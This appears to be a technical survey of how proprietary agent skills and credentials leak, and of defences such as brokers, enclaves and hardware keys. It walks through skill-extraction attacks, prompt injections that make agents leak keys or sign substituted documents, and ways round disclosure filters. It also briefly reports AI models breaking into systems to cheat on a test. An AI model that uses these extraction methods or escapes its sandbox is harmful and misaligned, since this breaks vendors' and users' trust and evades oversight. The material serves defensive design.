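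Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose a registry with four ways to publish a skill. A "transparent" skill is free and in plain text. A "licensed" one is encrypted until someone buys access. Only the developer can use "sealed" and "committed" skills, whose text is either encrypted under the developer's key or kept on the developer's device. Only the licensed type suits the consultancy, and it protects the method only from people who have not paid. After a purchase, the loading software decrypts the skill and puts it in the model's context, where the agent can repeat it. Shen and colleagues were mainly trying to stop malicious or altered skills, and none of the six attacks they consider involves a buyer who copies a skill.

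Companies already sell the results of hidden expertise in law, medical coding and security operations. The vendor runs the agent, and the customer sends it tasks.

| | Skill installed on the customer's machine | Skill run by the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer receives | The full instructions and scripts | A name, a short description and the results |
| What copying requires | Opening a folder | Getting the agent to disclose the skill, or inferring it from the agent's work |
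| What the vendor can do | Rely on a contract, and perhaps trace a leaked copy | Also filter, limit and record requests, or close the account |
| What the customer gives up | Nothing to the vendor | Whatever the task contains, such as the team's code |

The consultancy has much more control if it runs the skill itself. Four studies from 2026 tested the limits of that control against attackers who could only use the agent as a customer would.

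### Asking for the skill

*Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, from April, tested direct requests. The researchers installed ten popular public skills in OpenCode, a coding agent, and tried to obtain the full text of one of them through conversation alone. They wrote 120 requests, some plain and others with an invented justification or worked examples, and tested them on five AI models. They made up to three attempts at each request and scored the most successful one.

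They measured leakage in four ways, because a reply can give away a skill without copying it exactly. They checked whether the reply contained the complete text, how much its wording overlapped with the skill's, and how similar the meaning was, and they had another AI model estimate how much had leaked on a scale from 0 to 1.

Plain requests produced the complete text 48% of the time on average, with estimated leakage of 0.91. Asking the agent to work step by step raised the rate of complete copies to 72%. Counting only exact copies can understate leakage. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, never gave the complete text in response to a plain request, but its estimated leakage was 0.69.

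The target was a free public skill that nobody had told the agent to protect, so these rates are a poor guide to a vendor that tries to keep a secret. The researchers also tested three defences:

- **Screening requests:** an AI classifier caught all 120 attacks and flagged none of 120 harmless requests.
- **Instructing the agent:** SkillGuard-5, a set of rules placed before the skill's text, forbids paraphrases and translations as well as copies. It reduced complete copies to zero but left some leakage of meaning.
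- **Filtering replies:** a check on wording and meaning also reduced complete copies to zero, and cut estimated leakage from plain requests from 0.91 to 0.05.

The researchers then asked for the skill in Chinese or in different words. Complete copies almost disappeared, but estimated leakage stayed between 0.85 and 0.96. It is unclear how well the reply filter catches these versions. Its rule should block anything with estimated leakage of 0.60 or more, yet the published results list translations above 0.9 as having passed.

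The classifier's perfect score is limited evidence of protection, because every attack in the test asked for the skill's contents. A customer who submits only ordinary work makes no such request for the classifier to detect.

### Inferring a skill from the agent's steps

SigLeak, the attack that *Agent Skills Matter* introduced in July, uses ordinary work in this way. It requires access to the agent's steps, such as its tool calls and their output, which many products show so that customers can follow and correct the work. SigLeak runs the same harmless task twice, once normally and once with a request that the agent work without skills. Differences that recur across tasks probably come from the skill. An AI model writes them up as instructions, then designs further tasks to fill gaps in them.

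The researchers used 12 pairs of runs per skill and tested the copied skills on five kinds of work, including spreadsheets, questions about documents and mathematics. Agents with a copied skill succeeded 6.88 percentage points more often than agents with none. The original skills added about 9.0 points on average, so the copies gave roughly three quarters of the benefit.

But an attacker could have got part of that benefit without the vendor's agent. When an AI model wrote a skill from the public description of the task alone, success rose by 3.25 points, so only about half of SigLeak's gain seems to come from watching the agent. In tests with one model, SigLeak also recovered only about 20% of the original rules, compared with 13.5% for the skill written from the description.

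SkillGuard-5 was active throughout. The direct requests from the April study recovered nothing usable against it, but SigLeak still worked because none of its tasks asked for the skill.

A vendor can respond by showing customers less. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) describes software that rewrites the record of an agent's steps before the customer sees it. An AI model lists the formulas, thresholds and tool choices the vendor wants to protect. A person removes duplicates from the list, and another AI model replaces those details with general descriptions. The software keeps the final output and the order of the steps so that a customer can still check the work.

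Xu and colleagues had agents build skills from the records and tested them on 75 specialised tasks. Skills built from the original records delivered 44.7 to 67.1% of the improvement that the real skills gave, while those built from the rewritten records did slightly worse than no skill. RedAct can also add watermarks to the records in the form of harmless habits, such as a fixed action at the start of a task. A model trained on the records picks up the habit, and the vendor can later test for it. The simpler kinds of watermark were detectable in at least 93.6% of cases, with false alarms in at most 1.9%.

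That is a good result against someone working from a fixed set of published records. Xu and colleagues did not test against a customer who can keep choosing new tasks.

### Rebuilding a skill from its results

Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Daydreaming*, removed the steps altogether. Their attacker, in August, saw only the agent's final message and any files it returned. The attack treats the skill as an unknown system to identify by experiment:

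1. An AI model proposes competing guesses about what the skill does, for example that a security report lists alerts by severity or by time.
2. It designs an ordinary task on which the guesses predict different results. If no such task exists, it sends nothing.
3. The vendor's agent does the task, and the attacker keeps the guess that fits the result.
4. The attacker repeats this for the skill's general behaviour, then for its overall plan, and finally for each file.

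The attack used about 32 requests per skill. Tsai and colleagues judged each copy by whether it worked. If U is an agent's score on tasks that the attacker never saw, the share of the skill's value recovered is:

(U with the copy − U with no skill) ÷ (U with the original − U with no skill)

They calculated this both for the intermediate checks that an agent passed and for complete success on a task.

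| AI model running the vendor's skill | Recovered, by checks passed | Recovered, by complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 86.8% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.8% | 18.2% |

The headline figure of 86.8% is the best of three cases. On the stricter measure, two of the three copies recovered less than a third of the skill's value. The copies also looked little like the originals. The one taken from Claude Opus 5 contained about 1% of the original's 104 exact constants.

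No attack of this kind is guaranteed to recover the exact text. Suppose two skills differ only in a passage that never affects what the agent does. Every task gives the same results with either skill, so an attacker who starts with no reason to favour one has at most a 50% chance of picking the right one. This helps the consultancy very little, because a competitor would pay for what the method does and would not need its exact wording.

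The evidence has some weaknesses. The tests covered seven skills and only five tasks, and a copy sometimes did much better than the original. On one task, an audit of software dependencies, the copy taken from Kimi K3 succeeded completely in 71% of runs and the original in 14%. Repeating the attack also gave different results. In the main experiment, the copy from Claude Opus 5 passed 76% of checks. When Tsai and colleagues repeated the attack with the same settings as a baseline for testing defences, the new copy passed only 39.5%, less than the 56.6% passed by an agent with no skill.

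That makes the test of defences hard to interpret. A request detector, SkillGuard-5 and a filter for copied text were active in every experiment, and the researchers added four more defences one at a time. Only one, which blocked replies that shared a short run of words with the skill, lowered the share of checks passed, from 39.5% to 36.7%. The other three appeared to improve the copy, probably by chance. A better reason than these results to expect such defences to fail is that they look for suspicious requests and copied text, which this attack does not require.

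Hiding the agent's steps seemed to help. With the same tasks and Claude Opus 5, letting the attacker see the steps raised recovery from 71.6% to 87.0% measured by checks passed, and from 27.3% to 80.4% measured by complete success. Recovery rose no further when the attacker also knew the vendor's model and harness and had a copy of the agent without the skill for comparison.

### Skills in deployed science agents

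In the first three studies, the researchers put skills into agents they had set up themselves. In *SEEK* (October 2026), Gui, Zheng and colleagues tested 40 skills from eight existing platforms for scientific work. They scored replies from 0 to 1 and counted 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. For the five open-source platforms, they compared each reply with the real skill. For the three closed platforms, they relied mainly on how consistent repeated replies were, which closely tracked the comparison score where they could check it.

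All eight platforms leaked at least one skill, and four leaked every skill tested after a single direct request. Biomni, a closed platform, leaked nothing in response to single requests. But an automated attacker that could make up to 20 attempts and change its approach between them extracted all six of Biomni's skills, after 5.7 attempts on average. SEEK, the researchers' own attack, also keeps notes on what each reply reveals and uses them to choose the next request, and it needed 3.5 attempts.

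These platforms may not have tried very hard to keep their skills secret. Anyone can read the skills of the open-source ones. Biomni and SciencePal, another of the closed platforms, show skill texts on their skill-management pages, and both display complete skill files on screen while the agent works. Gui and colleagues left that on-screen display out of their scores. A vendor can therefore train its agent to refuse to reveal a skill and still show it to the customer in another part of the window.

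To test a deliberate defence, Gui and colleagues gave the open-source platform OpenScience a confidentiality policy that told the agent to check each reply and replace any disclosure with a fixed refusal. SEEK then extracted only one of six skills, down from five, and the three simpler methods extracted none. SEEK succeeded on its eleventh attempt, after piecing together enough partial answers to ask for the document section by section. It can also keep its notes when it starts a new conversation, so a guard that checks one conversation at a time may find only harmless questions.

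Another defence kept the skill out of the conversation. In the ClawBio platform's restricted mode, the agent receives a short description of each skill and can run skills only through a fixed function. None of the three simpler methods succeeded in this mode, but Gui and colleagues did not try SEEK on it. The approach suits fixed workflows better than it suits a review method that an AI model has to interpret for each piece of code.

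### Skill-as-API

*Skill-as-API* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, published in September, that lets one company's agent call another's skill. The calling agent sees the skill's name, version and description, a hint about when to use it, the types of data it accepts and returns, and the level of trust it requires. It does not see the code or the prompt. The owner can also hide a skill, so that requesting it returns the same error as requesting a skill that doesn't exist.

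The method stays with the owner because the prompt sits behind a private reference held by a function in the owner's program. A caller can supply only the inputs on the public list, which doesn't include the prompt, and the program drops anything else. No message in the protocol has a place for the prompt either. When the function calls an AI model, it puts the prompt in the system instructions and the caller's text in the user's part of the conversation.

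In a trial with three agents, one agent sent a proposed code change to a specialist and received a list of findings. None of the messages it received contained the specialist's checklist, which was about 1,200 characters long. The consultancy could offer its method in much the same way, returning findings without sending the method itself.

This guarantee is narrower than it may sound. It covers the channel between the two agents, so an owner who uses a hosted model still sends the prompt to that model's provider. The model also reads the checklist and the caller's text together, and could copy the checklist into the findings. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and set out which adversaries the protocol addresses:

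| Adversary | In scope? |
|---|---|
| A caller that reads the public description and sends ordinary inputs | Yes |
| A caller that also sends injections | Yes, though the model may still recite the prompt |
| Agents that pool what they have seen to work out a skill's data types | Partly |
| A caller that tries many inputs to learn the shape of the prompt | Partly |
| Someone who breaks into the owner's machine | No |
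| Someone who hijacks the caller's own AI model | No |
| A customer who builds an approximate copy from many legitimate results | No |

They tested the risk of recitation with ten injections, and none revealed the prompt. If p is the true chance that an injection succeeds, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

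(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.259

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 26%. Zhao and colleagues fairly describe the test as an illustrative spot check. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 trials without a leak. Even that would give limited assurance against a paying customer, who would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts if the rate were 1%.

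### Learning from results

Zhao and colleagues exclude copying from legitimate results because they consider it a fundamental limit of any skill that others can call. An interface can hide the skill's text and steps, but it has to return the consultancy's review. That review is worth buying only if it differs from what an ordinary agent would write, and the difference gives the developer evidence about the consultancy's method.

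The vendor can control only how quickly customers learn its method. Suppose the method flags any function longer than some whole number of lines between 1 and 1,000. Ten well-chosen submissions are enough to find the number, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A rule that depends on the code's purpose would take much longer to work out, and the attacker might never get it exactly right.

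Tsai and colleagues suggest making results less precise and limiting or auditing sequences of requests that seem designed to test the skill. Less precise results are less useful, since a developer needs to know which line is wrong and why. Limits on the number of requests also look weak. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic's models involved millions of exchanges, which gave the company a lot to detect, but an attacker who needs about 32 requests could spread them over a few weeks of normal code reviews.

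Moving parts of the method into ordinary code on the consultancy's server would stop an AI model from reciting them, but customers could still study what the code does. The remaining protection is contractual. Some vendors' terms of service forbid customers from reverse-engineering the service or using its results to build a competing one.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

Running the skill on the consultancy's server also forces the developer to send the team's code there. An enclave could keep both the skill and the code on the developer's laptop. The processor isolates the enclave's memory, so even the laptop's operating system cannot read it.

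The consultancy would still need to know that it was sending its method to a real enclave and not to a program that imitates one. Remote attestation provides this evidence:

1. The laptop loads a publicly available program into the enclave. The program contains no secrets yet.
2. The hardware and its trusted firmware measure the program, producing a value that changes if anyone alters the code, and sign the result.
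3. The consultancy checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and confirms that the evidence is recent.
4. It then sends the method over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, April 2026) uses this approach to run a whole agent on a personal device. It puts the agent's program, the AI model and any outside applications in separate enclaves, virtual machines that Arm calls realms. The companies that supply these parts do not trust one another or the device's ordinary operating system, but they all have to trust Arm's hardware and its firmware. The user trusts the device as a whole.

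If those assumptions hold, no company can read another's model, prompts or code, and the operating system cannot read any of them. The realms check each other's attestation, then exchange data through shared memory that the operating system cannot read. The operating system still controls the screen and keyboard, so it sees the user's requests and the answers.

The protection added less than 5.15% to the time per request, compared with running the same parts as ordinary programs. Abdollahi and colleagues could not buy hardware with this Arm feature, so they measured a prototype on a small, inexpensive computer board. With a model of about one billion parameters, a chatbot's typical answer took 290 seconds instead of 278. The result suggests that isolation adds little time, but not that a laptop could run a model capable of a good code review. If the agent used a larger model on a provider's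 servers, the method would have to leave the laptop, and the consultancy would need an attested enclave there too.

AgenTEE also excludes side channels, which reveal secrets through signs such as timing, and physical attacks on the hardware. These exclusions are more serious on a developer's laptop than in a guarded data centre, because a developer who wants the vendor's method has physical access to the machine and as much time as necessary.

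### What an enclave lets through

Forough and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on AgenTEE, explain in their survey that an enclave mainly protects data from whoever operates the machine, such as a cloud company that tries to read a customer's data from memory. It does not stop an agent from revealing the same data in its answers or tool calls. Attestation shows which program is running, and the enclave runs that program faithfully, even when the AI model inside prints the vendor's method. The hardware no longer protects an answer once it leaves the enclave.

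The developer both operates the laptop and types requests to the agent. An enclave could stop the developer from opening the skill's folder or finding the method in a log, but the agent inside the enclave still reads the method and answers the developer. Even if the hardware works perfectly, the consultancy is no better protected than if it ran the skill on its own server, where a customer can still ask for the method or work it out from the reviews.

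## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

An agent can use the developer's cloud key and repository token without reading them, unlike the consultancy's method, as long as something else attaches them to the right requests. But moving the key and token elsewhere in the developer's account would not hide them from the agent.

### Hiding a secret from a program that runs as its owner

"The application is you," according to Microsoft's *Applications and DLLs don't have privileges; users do*, which explains why Windows cannot reserve a setting for one trusted piece of code. The argument that a user cannot hide a secret from their own agent has three premises and a conclusion:

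1. Desktop operating systems give most permissions to user accounts, not to individual programs.
2. The agent's commands run in the user's account.
3. Some program in that account can obtain the secret without help from outside the account.
4. The agent can therefore do whatever that program does, and obtain the secret too.

Encrypting the secret doesn't protect it if the decryption key is also in the account. *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023) calls a design "doomed" if it relies on a client program to protect a secret from a local attacker, because the client can undo any protection it applied. For example, malware in the user's account can decrypt the passwords a browser has stored, read them from memory, or capture keys from outgoing network requests.

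Each of the usual barriers works by making one of the premises false, and fails if the premise becomes true again.

A password prompt temporarily removes the third premise. If a password manager is locked and the developer has memorised the master password, nothing in the account can decrypt the contents. Once the developer unlocks it, the passwords are in the memory of a program in the same account. An agent that runs for hours will probably still be running when the developer unlocks the password manager.

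A separate account removes the second premise, but only for files that the new account can't read. For example, the separate Windows account that OpenAI created for Codex's commands can read the user's files, so the developer would have to exclude the folders with keys from that access.

A container gives the agent its own view of the file system, containing only what the user puts there. It protects the cloud key unless the developer shares a whole home folder with the container or passes the key in as an environment variable. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that putting a stored secret into the agent's environment exposes it to any code the agent writes, even if the secret came from a secrets manager. Containers also usually share the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let the agent out.

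A separate machine is the strongest of the four, because it holds none of the developer's files unless someone copies them there. But the agent usually needs some credential to be useful. Even in OpenAI's recommended arrangement, the agent can read the key that connects its machine to OpenAI's service. OpenAI limits the damage by making that key useless for anything else.

The same-user argument is therefore sound, but it applies only to secrets that the agent's account can obtain. The developer can avoid this exposure by giving the key to a program outside that account, which uses it on the agent's behalf.

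### A request through a credential broker

A credential broker is a program of this kind. The personal agent OpenClaw includes one, which is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, a request that uses the developer's cloud key would go through these steps:

1. The developer types the key into a masked prompt, which saves it without putting it in the chat, and lists the exact web hosts that may receive it.
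2. When the agent runs a command, OpenClaw gives the command a placeholder where the key would normally be. The cloud service would reject the placeholder as an invalid key.
3. The command makes an ordinary request containing the placeholder, and its network settings direct the request to the broker.
4. The broker checks that it issued this placeholder to this command and that the destination is on the key's list. Otherwise it refuses.
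5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request to the cloud service over an encrypted connection.
6. The broker passes the service's reply back to the agent.

The broker has to read and change requests that programs normally encrypt all the way to the service. OpenClaw therefore configures the agent's commands to trust a certificate that the broker creates for itself. When a command ends, the broker cancels that command's permission to use the key.

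With Infisical's *Agent Proxy*, the agent can send requests without a credential, and the proxy adds the right one for the destination. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment with a broker in a container next to each agent. The broker also limits the number and size of the agent's requests. An audit there had found keys in shell start-up files and settings files that any account could read.

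These checks still let an agent do a great deal at a permitted site. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that makes the agent request a narrower permission first. This might allow one type of request to one address, with contents in a fixed format and a limited number of uses. For remote logins, the broker itself checks the other machine's identity and then runs an approved command there.

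In scripted tests of web requests, the API key leaked in every trial on two systems that gave the agent the key, and in no trial with CapSeal. The leak result follows almost directly from the design, because a script that never receives a key cannot print it. The broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request, so speed is no reason to avoid using a broker. The tests don't show whether CapSeal's narrower permissions add protection, because attempts to use credentials outside their permitted scope failed on all three systems, including the two without a broker.

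### What the broker depends on

A broker that holds every key is an attractive target. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a proposal to the group that develops internet standards, lists 11 threats and rates a break-in at the part that handles keys as the most severe. It cites a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies trust with their keys to AI services. Attackers put a credential-stealing program into LiteLLM's software packages, and the wider campaign took an estimated 300 gigabytes or more of compressed credentials. Hartman would split the broker into one part that decides on requests without ever handling a key and another that handles keys but acts only on signed decisions from the first.

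The broker also depends on the operating system to keep the agent out. Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system isolates programs from each other correctly and that the attacker has no administrator rights. If the broker runs in the same account as the agent's commands, those commands can read the broker's own files. For example, OpenClaw lets only the owning account read the private keys for its broker's certificates, but a command running in that account could still read them. The developer should run the broker under a different account or on a different machine.

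Programs can also ignore the settings that direct their traffic to the broker. A program that does so has only the placeholder, so the key stays safe, but it bypasses OpenClaw's optional list of permitted sites for other traffic. Hartman therefore wants firewalls to force traffic through the broker, but says this may not be feasible on shared development machines without containers.

Even if all this works, the destination receives the real key and may send it somewhere else. The main routes are:

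- **Redirects:** a service can answer a request by directing it to another address. A broker that followed the redirect with the key attached could deliver the key to a stranger. OpenClaw's broker does not follow redirects, and it checks each redirected request as a new one.
- **Replies that repeat the request:** some services include the request in an error message or a test page. The key would then come back to the agent in the reply. OpenClaw states that its broker does not prevent this. CapSeal removes credentials from replies, but a filter may miss a key that the service has encoded.
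- **Requests that publish their contents:** OpenClaw's broker fills in placeholders in the body of a request as well as in its login field. If the agent put the repository token's placeholder in a public comment, the comment would be going to a permitted site, and the broker could publish the real token. A broker that adds the token only to the login field avoids this.
- **New credentials:** if the cloud key allows its holder to create more keys, the agent could request one through the broker and read it in the reply.

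The last route shows why restricting only the destination of a request is weak protection. Jin and colleagues count a working equivalent of a secret as a leak, and their limits on the type and address of a request could block the creation of new keys. The developer could also remove the key's permission to create new keys at the cloud company.

### The Corvic experiments

The company Corvic sells a broker called Security Vault, and its researchers tested it in September 2026. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, first divide a leak into five stages:

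1. **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable key in a message, a source file or a tool's settings.
2. **Propagation:** the agent system copies the key into its context, logs, memory and generated code.
3. **Trigger:** a prompt injection or an ordinary error leads the agent to reveal or misuse the key.
4. **Execution:** the key's permissions allow someone to read, change or delete data.
5. **Persistence:** a copy of the key keeps working outside the agent.

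A broker can prevent the first two stages, since a key that never enters the agent's environment cannot spread from there. It does not prevent the fourth stage, because an agent can make a destructive request through the broker without having the key. It also does not make a key expire sooner if the key leaks some other way.

The researchers ran code in Corvic's sandbox and gave it access to one stored connection at a time, either to GitHub or to FRED, a public database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of each probe before running it.

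The positive control was a request to GitHub that required a login. The code supplied no credential, but GitHub returned the identity of the logged-in account, so the vault must have added one. Without this control, finding no key anywhere else might have meant only that the sandbox had no working connection.

The negative controls were requests that should not have carried a key. Three test services that send back whatever they receive returned no sign of a key. OpenAI's service, for which the vault had supplied no key, rejected the request as unauthenticated. The researchers also found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in 12 file locations where programs commonly store credentials. Two addresses where cloud machines can often get their own credentials did not respond.

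All 16 probes gave the expected result. This total excludes one failure, because the researchers scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure. The FRED connection was set up to send its key in a request header, but FRED requires the key in the web address and returned an error. Nothing leaked, but the agent could not use the connection.

This failure also weakens the FRED experiment as evidence of security, because nothing in it shows that the vault was adding a key. The GitHub experiment is the main evidence that the vault sends a key to the right place and nowhere else.

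Kenney and colleagues describe their study as a small functional check. They tested their own product in their own account, and did not test redirects, a permitted service that an attacker had taken over, or many requests at once. They also did not have an AI model attack the vault. They searched for keys by looking for common formats, which can miss unusual ones. The result is good evidence that the basic design worked in an ordinary case, but little evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker.

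The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is likelihood multiplied by impact, both of which the researchers judged on a scale from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the score for a key sent to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4. The score for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12.

The score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, the smallest proportional drop of the eight. A one-point drop in one rating would produce this change, for example from 4 × 5 to 3 × 5. The vault changes who holds the token but not what the token allows, so a token that can delete the developer's repository can still do so when the vault supplies it. To lower the score much further, the developer would have to create a token with fewer permissions at the code-hosting site, or have another program check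 each action.

### Exposure after a leak

If every request passes through a broker, the broker has to understand each service's requests, and the agent stops working if the broker fails. Hartman therefore prefers to have the broker use the long-lived key to get a temporary token with narrow permissions, which the agent then uses directly. The large cloud companies and GitHub all offer such tokens. For services that don't, Hartman would still pass every request through the broker. He treats giving the agent the real key and revoking it afterwards as a last resort.

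The agent can read a temporary token, so it can also leak one. How long the leak matters depends on when the token expires and when somebody revokes it. If L is the credential's remaining lifetime and R is the time until services stop accepting it because of a revocation, the exposure E is the shorter of the two:

E = min(L, R)

Suppose a 90-day key and a 15-minute token both leak immediately after they are issued:

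| Credential | Remaining lifetime | Time to revocation | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day key | 90 days | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 90-day key, leak not noticed | 90 days | Never | 90 days |
| 15-minute token | 15 minutes | 24 hours | 15 minutes |
| 15-minute token, leak not noticed | 15 minutes | Never | 15 minutes |
| Key with no expiry, leak not noticed | Unlimited | Never | Unlimited |

If the developer revokes the 90-day key after 24 hours, a thief has 96 times as long to use it as the 15-minute token. If nobody notices the leak, the thief has 8,640 times as long. The token expires after 15 minutes in either case, which is its main advantage because owners often fail to revoke leaked credentials.

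Revocation can also take longer than it appears to, because services sometimes cache an earlier decision to accept a credential and may keep accepting it for a while after the owner revokes it. Hartman considers some delay unavoidable and relies mainly on short credential lifetimes.

Fifteen minutes can still be long enough for serious harm. In the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed, the agent began copying data after five minutes. The calculation also covers only a copied token. If an outsider is steering the developer's agent, the agent may be able to request a new token each time the old one expires, in which case the exposure lasts as long as the outsider controls the agent.

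A service can make a copied token less useful by requiring each request to carry a signature from a private key that belongs to the agent. According to the SANS Institute, where Hartman works, a thief cannot replay such a token. But in the threat model, Hartman notes that a thief who takes both the token and the private key can use them together. In that design, the agent creates the private key itself, so an agent that leaks the token could also leak the key.

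### Keys that stay in hardware

A security chip can hold the private key and sign requests without ever releasing the key. No program on the laptop, including the developer's own, can then obtain the key, so the third premise of the same-user argument is permanently removed.

People already log in this way with passkeys. A phone or laptop holds a different private key for each site and uses it to sign a challenge, a random value that the site sends for one login. The browser tells the device which site is asking, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature that the real one would accept. An agent cannot use a passkey by itself, because every use requires a person to do something, such as touch a sensor.

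Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes an equivalent for agents. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps a key in hardware for each service the agent uses. The harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so the AI model has no say in which service a signature is for. The design considers four attackers:

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What the design should prevent | What remains possible |
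|---|---|---|---|
| Content injector | Text that the agent reads | Obtaining a key, or logging in to a service the user has not set up | Misusing the services that the user has allowed |
| Code on the same machine | A program in the user's account, such as a malicious package | Copying a key | Asking the authenticator to sign, if it can't tell which program is asking |
| Network attacker | Servers that the agent contacts, and what they receive | Reusing a captured login message | Collecting any other data the agent sends |
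| Compromised cloud image | The software in the agent's cloud sandbox | Receiving the keys, which the hardware releases only to software it recognises | Anything that a flaw in the hardware's own checks would allow |

Ganesan excludes attackers with administrator rights on the laptop, physical attacks on the chip, a compromised company login system, and a person who knowingly approves something harmful.

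The user sets limits by signing a mandate, which lists the services and actions the agent may use, an expiry date, and the actions that need fresh approval. Routine actions within the mandate need nothing further. If the developer's mandate requires approval for publishing software, the process is as follows:

1. The agent asks to publish a new version, and the package registry sends a challenge.
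2. The authenticator finds that the mandate allows publishing but requires approval.
3. It sends a description of this exact action to the developer's phone.
4. The developer approves with an ordinary passkey. This signature covers the action, the registry's address and the challenge.
5. The authenticator adds its own signature. The registry checks both and issues a short-lived token, which works only together with the agent's hardware key.

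A copy of the signed message is almost useless because the message has two protections that a repository token lacks. Another service would reject the copy because the message names the registry. The registry would reject a second use because each challenge works only once and a counter in the message has to rise every time.

Ganesan has not built the full system, so there are no measurements of its speed, security or ease of use. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two. The three include the Shai-Hulud worm, which used stolen tokens to publish infected packages. In one of the other two, a malicious bug report led an agent to copy private code into a public project. A mandate limited to certain projects would have prevented that, but the bug report could still have misled the agent within those projects.

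The weakest part of the design is how the authenticator identifies the program requesting a signature. It is supposed to sign only for programs it started, but most desktop systems offer no hardware-backed proof of which program made a request. Microsoft described a similar difficulty in identifying a piece of code inside an account. Services also have to accept the new signatures. For those that don't, Ganesan falls back on a broker that holds ordinary tokens.

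### Stopping theft but not misuse

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) built and tested a related system for agents that sign documents and code changes. They ran their main tests with software that imitates a hardware key store, and confirmed that the system also worked with a real security chip.

One study tested three open AI models with instructions injected into documents and emails. When the private key was an ordinary file, the agent read it out in 22.2% of attempts. Moving the key into a credential store stopped this because there was no longer a file to read. But with the other protections off, injections still got the agent to sign the wrong document in 22.2% of attempts. The store was a confused deputy, because it received a valid request and had no way to check whether the request matched what the user wanted.

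With every protection on, none of the 144 attacks succeeded, compared with 18.1% overall without them. The most important protection is a commitment, in which the user registers a hash of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything. A hash is a short value that changes if anyone alters the document. The system then signs only that document. This protection doesn't depend on the AI model's behaviour or require an approval prompt at signing.

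A commitment works only if the user already knows what the agent should sign. The developer could commit to a finished patch, but not to a fix the agent has yet to write. In that case, a second AI model compares the request with the user's instructions, and then a person has to approve it. The second model blocked every substituted file that had an unrelated name, but it blocked none in 60 trials when the file had a plausible name, such as that of a later version of the expected contract.

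The protection for uncommitted work therefore depends on the person approving the request. Sambrook and Sovio report no successful attacks in this situation either, but their test treated an unanswered approval request as a refusal. The test shows that the system asked before signing. It did not measure whether a busy developer would have noticed the wrong document, and the high acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts suggests that many would not.

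Hardware signing is also slower, at about 350 milliseconds per signature on the security chip, or 1.4 seconds with the second AI model. That is fast enough for signing code changes and documents, but not for a program that signs every request it sends. The developer would also need separate keys for the agent and for personal use. If they shared a key and the agent could run ordinary signing commands on the laptop, the agent could get signatures without passing any of the checks.

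## How the threat model decides what the design must cover

Brokers, hardware keys and separate accounts all take work to set up, and a team may not need all of them. Short-lived keys may be enough if the team fears only careless mistakes. If the developer wants to copy the consultancy's method, no broker on the laptop will help. The team can work out what it needs by pairing each secret with each description of the agent and deciding what the design should do in each case.

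### Sixteen combinations of secret and adversary

Suppose the developer's team settles on this design for code reviews:

- The agent's tools, including those that read files, run in a container that holds the code and the review skill but no credentials.
- The harness runs outside the container and handles all traffic to the model provider.
- The container can connect only to a broker, which runs under a separate account and holds the repository token and the licence key.
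- The broker lets the agent fetch the team's code and post one review comment in the team's private repository. It sends the licence key only to the consultancy's server.
- The team keeps the cloud key where neither the container nor the broker can read it.

In the table, "prevented" means the design stops the harm as long as the container, the broker and the separate account work as intended. "Limited" means the harm can happen but the design caps it, for example by restricting who sees the result. "Detected" means the design only leaves evidence for someone to act on, and "excluded" means it offers no protection. The marks cover misusing a secret as well as copying it.

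| Secret | Erring agent | Steered agent | User-directed agent | Agent with its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | Prevented: the agent has no key to paste | Prevented: a stranger's text cannot make the agent send a key it cannot reach | Excluded: the developer can use the key without the agent | Prevented: the agent cannot reach the key unless it breaks out of the container |
| Review method | Limited: the agent may quote the method, but only in the private repository | Limited: a stranger's text may make the agent quote it, but only people with access to the repository can read it | Excluded: the developer can open the skill's folder | Detected: the agent could store parts of the method in its reviews for later use, and the saved reviews are the only evidence |
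| Repository token | Limited: the agent cannot copy the token, but can post a wrong comment | Limited: the agent may post a comment that a stranger dictated | Excluded: the developer can read and use the token | Limited: the agent can use its one comment for its own purpose |
| Licence key | Prevented: the broker keeps the key from the agent | Prevented: the broker sends the key only to the consultancy | Detected: the consultancy's server can notice the same key in use on several machines | Prevented: the agent cannot copy the key |

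In all six prevented cells, the protection works because the agent never holds the secret, so it doesn't depend on how the AI model behaves. The protection is least certain against a capable model with its own aim, which might look for a flaw in the container. OpenAI's models were pursuing such an aim when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to cheat on a test. A team that takes this possibility seriously should move the cloud key to a different machine.

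These marks apply to one task only. If the developer asks the agent to deploy the code, the agent has to use the cloud key through the broker. It could then misuse the actions that the broker permits, so the three cells marked "prevented" for that key become "limited" at best.

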